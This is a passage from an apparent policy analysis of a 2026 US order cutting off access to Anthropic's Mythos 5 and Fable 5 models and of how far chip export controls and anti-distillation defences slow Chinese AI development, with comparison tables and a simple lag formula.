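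Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July, in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, that Legion dropped the case after Lutnick withdrew the requirement. The court never ruled on whether access to a model is an export. BIS's November 2026 rule does not settle the question either, because it restricts the remote use of chips and does not mention access to models. Other developers must therefore assume that they could receive a similar letter and would have to obey it before challenging it.

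### What defenders lost

Security teams and attackers use such models to look for the same flaws, and the order took the models away from both for these periods:

| Who lost access | Model | Time without it |
|---|---|---|
| All customers, in every country | Fable 5 | about 18 days |
| Approved US organisations | Mythos 5 | at least 14 days |
| Other Glasswing partners, including those abroad | Mythos 5 | at least 18 days |
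| Anthropic's foreign staff | Mythos 5 | 14 days |
| Anthropic's foreign staff | Fable 5 | 18 days |

It is uncertain exactly when some Mythos users gained or regained access. Anthropic still had to reconnect the approved organisations after 26 June, and some of them may not have had Mythos 5 before, since it had started with only a few partners. On 30 June the company was still discussing with the government access for other partners at home and abroad. It announced on 1 July that access to both models was back, but did not mention those partners separately.

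More than 80 security executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government in an open letter to lift the order. Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security, argued that defence improves when defenders find the same flaws as attackers and fix them faster. CEPA, a Washington think tank, concluded that an order meant to stop cyberattacks had hurt the people who defend against them.

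The harm was probably much greater for Mythos users than for Fable users. Fable's safeguards already blocked a lot of security work, and Anthropic had argued that weaker models could do what the Amazon report described. If so, a defender who lost Fable 5 could do the same work with Opus 4.8. No other model matched Mythos 5, so its users had no full replacement. Anthropic had also already vetted these users, and the reported jailbreak concerned the safeguards on Fable, which they did not need for security work.

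According to Semafor, US officials were also concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly referring to a South Korean telecommunications company. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* mentions a report that a Chinese group had gained access to a model. Officials could have dealt with a doubtful partner by naming it in the letter, leaving the others with access.

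There is little hard evidence of damage. Legion made the most specific claim, that losing Fable 5 had done it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, but the harm was commercial and no court tested the claim. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports, without giving examples, that the loss stunted allies' cyber capabilities. Nobody appears to have counted the flaws that went unrepaired or linked a particular break-in to the shutdown. Both models had been out for only three days, so few organisations can have depended on them heavily. A shutdown of the same length a year after launch would be far more disruptive.

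There is no public evidence that the order stopped an attack. An attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could still use other models, and Anthropic found that some, including Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the reported exploit.

Some of the harm to defenders continued after access returned. In July Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders and waste computing power. The order affected her colleagues for less than three weeks, but the stricter classifier affects them every day, so over a year it could well hinder defenders more.

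The shutdown also alarmed allied governments. European lawmakers described Washington's power over the models as a "kill switch" and said Europe needed its own AI. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) described the shutdown as a warning to foreign customers not to build their future on American AI. Nvidia faces the same suspicion over location checks on its chips, but in June 2026 an American product actually stopped working for customers abroad because of a government order.

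### Giving vetted defenders the models first

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had chosen a different approach. Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints in full, gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary system for releasing models with advanced cyber capabilities in stages:

1. The NSA's director decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", based on classified tests of what it can do in a cyberattack.
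2. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company.
3. The developer and the government choose trusted partners, who get the model early to protect critical infrastructure.
4. The developer releases the model more widely.

A draft from May would have allowed the government up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order also directed CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It created a clearinghouse to check reported flaws and coordinate repairs. The White House launched the clearinghouse in July as Gold Eagle, as Moussouris noted.

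The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by a supporter of AI oversight, accuses the administration of bypassing its own voluntary system to use the fastest and least accountable power it had. The letter did not violate the order, because Lutnick relied on the 2018 Act and the order does not forbid the use of other laws. But a developer reading the order on 3 June would reasonably have concluded that it needed no licence to release a model. The administration saw Fable 5 as the order's first test case and, according to several people who spoke to Fox Business, had told Anthropic so.

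The voluntary system had a quieter test on 26 June, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" towards wider release, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". Other customers had to wait for the new model but kept what they were already using, and defenders in the group could start work at once.

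Staged release suits software flaws because defenders need time to confirm each flaw the model finds, write and test a repair, and install it on every affected computer. If attackers get the same model on the same day, they need to find only one flaw that nobody has repaired yet. A head start of a few weeks helps most with flaws that are quick to fix. It helps less with old equipment in a hospital or power station, which may go years without an update, and it helps only while attackers have no comparable model.

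Choosing the partners is the difficult part. A longer list brings in more defenders but also gives spies more places to steal access from. The government may know from intelligence that a company has hidden ties to China, which is a good reason to give officials a role in the choice. However, the 26 June list consisted of US institutions, while much of the software they run comes from companies and volunteers in other countries. A programmer in Germany who maintains a widely used library may be the best person to fix it but have no way onto an American list. Lutnick also kept the right to change the list "at any time", so a hospital or bank could not be sure of keeping the tool.

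Anthropic and the administration disagree less than the dispute suggests about whether the government should be able to block an unsafe release. Anthropic accepts that it should, but wants a law with a clear and fair procedure. Two days before the letter, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory testing of models by qualified third parties, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set the standards. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", and that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

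## How far the measures have slowed Chinese AI development

In 2026 most estimates put the best Chinese models between four and eight months behind the best American ones. Export controls and better security probably account for part of that gap, but nobody can directly measure how much. The clearest signs of an effect are that some Chinese developers have run short of chips or expect to release their next models late.

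### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI compares models on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese model so far and counts the time since the leading American model was at that level, treating scores within one point as equal. Up to December 2025 the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier.

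Later estimates rely on different models and tests:

| When | Comparison | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with leading American models | about 8 months | CAISI |
| May 2026 | Best open-weight models with best closed models | 4 months on average since January | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | about 6 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models | 4 to 7 months | NDTV, citing the UK AI Security Institute |
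| Autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months | Tom's Hardware, citing Epoch AI |

The British institute had put the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025. According to Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*, the institute's tests covered finding security flaws, analysing encryption and carrying out cyberattacks, so the estimate may not hold for other skills.

The gap in months can shrink even if the gap in ability does not. At the end of 2025, the best American model on Epoch AI's index scored 154 points and the best Chinese model scored 145, about nine points and eight months behind. In early 2026, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trailed closed ones by a similar eight points but only four months. The leading models were improving faster, so each month of delay meant a larger difference in points.

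Some reports have put the gap much lower. The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat two leading American models on some benchmarks in July 2026, and that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that the gap had shrunk from months to weeks. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) adds that K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on Arena's widely used text ranking, at 40% lower cost.

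American developers then released stronger models. Tom's Hardware reports that in late November the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47. Part of that difference comes from a recent change in the firm's tests. The article also includes an unsourced forecast that the gap will grow to as much as nine months.

Other low estimates compare scores instead of dates. Stanford University's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026 and called the gap "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* describes a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark and an Anthropic model scored 83.4. Scores bunch together near the top of a benchmark,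 so a small difference there can take months to close. DeepSeek's model fell 18.9 points short of a perfect score, about 14% more than the Anthropic model's 16.6.

Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* explains that many developers, including American ones, also buy training data to raise their scores on benchmarks where they are behind. It predicts that the GLM-5.3 model will be good at a narrower range of tasks than the best American models. If so, the practical gap between them is larger than the benchmarks show.

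The estimates of the gap vary in size, but all put the US ahead. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year consistently show Chinese models behind, although people constantly describe China as catching up or even winning.

### Computing power on each side

The gap in computing power is much larger than the gap in models. Epoch AI estimates that China owns about a fifth as much AI computing power as Google. It also estimates that smuggled chips, equivalent to 660,000 H100s, made up about a third of China's total at the end of 2025. Together, these estimates imply that China has the equivalent of roughly 2 million H100s and Google 10 million, though they may not refer to exactly the same date. Google is only one of several American companies with very large data centres.

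*Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (Baptista and Pan) cites estimates from the research firm IDC that suppliers shipped about 2 million AI accelerators (chips for training and running models) in China in the first half of 2026. Nvidia's shipments fell 44% from a year earlier to 678,000, while Huawei's rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. Nvidia still had 34% of the market, compared with 28% for Huawei and 7% for Alibaba's chip unit, the next largest Chinese supplier.

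IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it counted or whether it included smuggled ones. The figures also conflict with Jensen Huang's statement, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. Huang may have meant only some of Nvidia's products.

Huawei's chips are much slower than Nvidia's latest. Tom's Hardware compares Huawei's newest training chip, planned for late 2026, with Nvidia's newest:

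| | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia Rubin R200 |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit operations per second (trillions) | 2,000 | 35,000 to 50,000 |
| Memory | 144 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 19.2 to 22 TB/s |
| Connection to other chips | 2 TB/s | 2.6 TB/s |

The 950DT performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is around 8,000, half that of an H100. Huawei plans to double its chips' computing power in late 2027 and again in late 2028, according to RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* (2025). If it succeeds, a single Huawei chip will match the H100's TPP about four years after the H100 was Nvidia's leading product.

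The connection speeds are much closer, which suits Huawei's approach of linking many weaker chips into one large system. Eric Xu, its rotating chairman, acknowledged that "gaps still exist" between individual chips but said Huawei's confidence came from these systems. The systems need more chips for the same work, however, and China has trouble making enough.

The shipments can be converted into H100s to show their rough scale. If each of Huawei's 572,000 accelerators had a TPP of 8,000:

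572,000 × 8,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 290,000 H100s

Huawei shipped a mix of models, so the real figure could be well above or below this. But the H200s and similar chips that BIS approved for China between December 2025 and May 2026 would have supplied about three times as much computing power if Beijing had let them all in.

### What Chinese developers report

Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers within 48 hours of releasing Kimi K3, because demand had almost reached the limit of what its chips could serve. The Korea Times reports that users also found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models. Fedasiuk, who thought China had caught up in model quality, expected the chip shortage to limit how many people Chinese companies could serve. Benchmarks do not measure this effect, since a tester needs to run the model only a few thousand times.

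Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips* cites a report by The Information that Moonshot trained its K3 model partly on Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from China. No single Chinese cloud company had enough of them, so Moonshot combined chips from at least two. Its engineers had to improve the network between separate data centres. Customers who wanted large servers with Chinese chips reportedly waited up to six months.

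The most specific forecast of a delay also concerns Moonshot. It has released a major model about every six months: K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that Moonshot expects the interval to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, The Business Times reports. The person estimated that K4 could slip to around mid-2027. At the old pace it would have been due in January 2027, so the delay would be about half a year.

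That forecast is for a complete cut-off, but the November 2026 rule still allows rentals below its limit, and BIS can license larger ones. Moonshot is looking for chips in Europe and has talked to at least one data centre about renting clusters of 8,000 or more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. A cluster that size is far above the limit, so the supplier would need a licence for new chips. Moonshot has also reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

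Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that American safeguards against distillation had held it up, and that the new limits on rented chips could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.AI instead released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it perform as well as models three or four times its size. If so, the chip shortage has also pushed Z.AI to use its chips more efficiently.

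These accounts are anonymous, and a developer has reasons to exaggerate a shortage. It might hope that Beijing will allow more Nvidia imports, or want an excuse for a model that is late for other reasons. But the subscription pause was public and lost Moonshot customers, and Chinese investors describe the same problem. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* quotes Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, as calling the combination of chip limits and safeguards against distillation a "total lockdown" in the short term.

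The effect varies among Chinese AI companies. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres, while other developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips. The founder of a Chinese education company said that companies building applications on existing models have barely noticed the restrictions, because few of them train models and those that do can manage with ordinary chips.

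### Why the gap does not measure the effect of controls

Measuring how much the controls have slowed China would require comparing its current lag behind the United States with the lag it would have without them. Nobody can observe the second lag, but there are good reasons to think China would still be behind. For example, American companies have far more money. Stanford counts $285.9 billion of private investment in American AI in 2025, over 20 times the disclosed Chinese figure, though the Chinese figure misses much state-backed funding. American developers would therefore probably own more chips even without export controls.

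The controls have also been incomplete for most of their history. Chinese developers got computing power through altered chips, smuggling, lapses in enforcement, licensed sales and rentals abroad. A small gap under these conditions shows little about what strict controls would do. If Moonshot did train Kimi K3 on Blackwell chips, for example, the model's success reflects a failure to enforce the controls and does not show that a developer can do without the chips.

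Regardless of the chip rules, Chinese developers narrow the gap by training on answers from American models (distillation), reading published research and building on one another's open-weight models. If American companies had stopped all distillation in 2024, the gap in 2026 might have been wider under the same chip rules.

The gap was widest in May 2024 and mostly narrower afterwards, while the government tightened the written rules. This does not establish that the controls failed, because their effect builds slowly. A chip works for years after its purchase, so a ban on new sales reduces a country's computing power only gradually compared with its rivals'. The controls may also matter more as training runs grow, because a developer that could gather enough chips for a 2024 model may not be able to gather enough for a 2027 one.

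The best available evidence of how far the measures have slowed Chinese developers would come from a sudden change that affected some of them more than others. The November 2026 rule is such a change, since it should hurt Moonshot more than DeepSeek. But American companies were improving their defences against distillation at the same time, which makes the rule's effect harder to isolate, and by early December it had been in place for only a few weeks.

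### A simple estimate of the lag

A short formula can show how chip controls and security work together, though it cannot replace the missing comparison. It starts from the fact that developers keep finding ways to reach the same result with less computing. Suppose the computing needed halves every 8 months. A rival with less computing power can then reach today's best model by waiting until the requirement has fallen to what it has:

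lag in months = 8 × log2(R) + d − 8 × log2(k)

R is how many times less computing power the rival has, d is the delay in months before it learns new techniques, and k is the factor by which copying reduces the computing it needs. The term log2(R) is the number of halvings that make up for the shortage. With the illustrative values R = 10, d = 6 and k = 4:

1. Ten times less computing power takes about 3.3 halvings to make up, or 8 × 3.3 ≈ 27 months.
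2. Learning the techniques late adds 6 months.
3. Copying saves a factor of four, which is worth two halvings, or 16 months.

27 + 6 − 16 = 17 months

Nobody has measured R, d and k well enough to treat this as a prediction. The evidence for the halving time is better but still uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows one way to estimate it, which is to identify newer models that match an older model's capability with less training computation.

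*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that efficiency improved 22,000-fold in ten years, meaning the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.3 months. Its own experiments account for a gain of only about 3,360-fold, or a halving every 10 months. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates of efficiency gains from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools three estimates for training and one for running models, and gets a halving time of about 9 months, with a range of 4 to 20 months.

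The choice makes a large difference to the lag, even with the other values unchanged:

| Estimate | Halving time | Lag with R = 10, d = 6, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| *The Closing Window*, fastest | 2 months | 9 months |
| *The Closing Window*, slowest | 7.6 months | 16 months |
| Tadepalli, central | 9 months | 18 months |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 10 months | 19 months |
| Tadepalli, slowest | 20 months | 32 months |

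Eight months is still a reasonable assumption, close to the middle of the newer estimates. If efficiency improves much faster than that, chip controls delay a rival less, because the rival soon needs far fewer chips for the same result.

### How chip controls and security add up

The formula makes it possible to compare measures that otherwise have little in common. Starting from the 17-month example and keeping the 8-month halving time:

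| Change | New values | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | R = 10, d = 6, k = 4 | 17 months |
| Smuggling and licences double the rival's chips | R = 5 | 9 months |
| Stricter chip controls halve the rival's chips | R = 20 | 25 months |
| Better defences halve the savings from copying | k = 2 | 25 months |
| Better secrecy delays new techniques by 3 more months | d = 9 | 20 months |
| The last three together | R = 20, d = 9, k = 2 | 36 months |

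Making copying half as effective slows a rival as much as halving its chips. A government that halved a rival's chips while letting copying become twice as effective would gain nothing. This could easily happen, because a developer with fewer chips has more reason to copy. The months of delay in the table can therefore be added together only if a rival does not respond to one measure by evading another.

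The formula does not apply to stolen weights, because a rival that steals a finished model has it immediately, whether R is 10 or 1,000. Better protection of weights is more like insurance than the other measures are. It adds nothing to the lag in a year when no one attempts a theft, but it may preserve the entire lag in a year when someone does.

The formula also explains why controls rarely produce a permanent lead. If they raise R from 5 to 10 and keep it there, the rival reaches each model 8 months later than it otherwise would, and that delay grows each year only if the shortage also grows.

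### Checking the formula against real models

With plausible numbers, the formula predicts too long a lag. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-5, though it labels the figure speculative. Its estimate for Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the best Chinese models of late 2025, is 4.2 × 10^24, or about 16 times less. With R = 16 and the earlier values for d and k:

(8 × 4) + 6 − 16 = 22 months

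OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The American testing centre CAISI rated GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, as similar to GPT-5.2, which is newer and stronger than GPT-5. China therefore matched GPT-5 within ten months, about a year before the expected date of around June 2027.

The main reason is probably that the formula holds the rival's chips constant. In reality Chinese companies buy, rent, smuggle and make more every month. If their computing power doubles every G months, the chip shortage closes from both sides:

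lag = log2(R ÷ k) ÷ (1/8 + 1/G) + d

With G = 12, again an illustrative value, the lag behind GPT-5 falls from 22 months to about 16, and the lag in the first example falls from 17 months to 12. Both are still longer than the measured gap. The measured gap may be shorter because copying saves more than a factor of four, new techniques spread in less than six months, or Chinese models do better on benchmarks than in use.

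The formula leaves out several other things:

- **Scale:** Some techniques save much more computing in large training runs than in small ones, as the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* showed. A rival that can afford only small runs gets less from the same idea, which makes the lag longer.
- **Research:** Developers find new techniques by running experiments, which also need chips. A shortage may therefore slow the rival's own discoveries as well as its training.
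- **Running the model:** R counts computing power for training. A developer that reaches the same level as an American rival may still lack the chips to serve as many customers.

The measures also take effect at different times. Kyle Chan told VOA that defences against copying are likely to slow intermediate releases first. Limits on rented chips mainly affect the next generation of models, and much of that effect will appear only when those models are due. If Chan is right, the models released in early December 2026 mostly reflect the old rules on renting chips.

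### Whether controls build up Chinese chipmakers

The main objection to chip controls is that they give Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a protected market, which may reduce R in the long run. Jensen Huang argues that the controls have forced Nvidia to give up a $50 billion market.

There is good evidence that Chinese chipmakers are gaining. Nine of the 11 that IDC tracks increased their shipments in the first half of 2026. Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI processor revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before. Semafor's *Chinese tech grapples with compute shortage* reports that Chinese chipmakers' profits rose 2,850% in the first half of the year, though an increase that large also means they started from very little.

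Software may matter more than sales, because most AI developers depend on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. DeepSeek designed V4 to run on Huawei's chips using CANN, Huawei's equivalent of CUDA, and gave Huawei, but not Nvidia, early access to the model. This gives other companies that want to run V4 cheaply a reason to buy Huawei's chips. Once they have done the work of switching, they may not return to Nvidia even if the United States lifts the controls.

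Three facts weaken the objection. The first is that Beijing itself protects its chipmakers. It has held back H200s and discouraged companies from using the H20, and lifting the American controls would not remove that protection. Opponents can reply that Beijing distrusts American suppliers because Washington has cut off supplies before, but Beijing's goal of self-reliance is older than the controls.

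A protected market also does not give a chipmaker the machines it needs. SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's chips, lacks the most advanced lithography equipment and gets far fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does. Huawei aimed to make about 750,000 of its 950PR chips in 2026, too few to meet demand, and the price rose by about 20%. Controls on chipmaking equipment are so important to the argument because a guaranteed market did not solve these problems quickly.

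Finally, the extra Chinese chips are few compared with the American ones that buyers wanted. Huawei shipped roughly 270,000 more accelerators in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. At a TPP of 8,000 each, those equal about 140,000 H100s. In roughly the same period, companies applied to send China about 2.5 million more H200s and similar chips than BIS approved. Even if the controls caused all of Huawei's growth, they withheld about 18 times as much computing power as they added. The 2.5 million figure surely overstates how many more chips Nvidia could have delivered or Beijing would have let in, but it would have to be about 18 times too high to reverse the result.

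That comparison covers half a year, while opponents of the controls worry mainly about the next five or ten years. SMIC aims to increase its production of advanced wafers fivefold within two years. If it succeeds and Huawei doubles the speed of each chip as planned, Huawei's output of computing power could grow about tenfold by the end of 2027 or soon after. This assumes that the chips stay about the same size and that Huawei keeps its share of the wafers. The increase would be enough to replace most of the computing power that the controls withhold today, though American companies will also have more and faster chips by then. Chinese manufacturers have fallen short of such plans before, and SMIC's plan still depends partly on foreign machines.

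The two sides are therefore partly arguing about different periods. Controls almost certainly reduce China's computing power now, but they may increase it later if they lead China to expand its chip factories much sooner than it otherwise would. How to weigh these effects depends on when advanced AI matters most. If decisive advances are likely by 2028, there is good reason to accept stronger Chinese competition in the 2030s. Slower progress would strengthen the case for keeping China buying American chips.

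Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" because it should show whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western systems. As of late November 2026, developers still sought Nvidia chips for such runs. Analysts in 2025 had expected Huawei's chips to serve mainly for running finished models. Moonshot, whose overseas supply was at risk, was only planning to ask Chinese chipmakers about training. If DeepSeek or Z.AI trains a leading model entirely on Huawei's chips in 2027, the objection will be much stronger.
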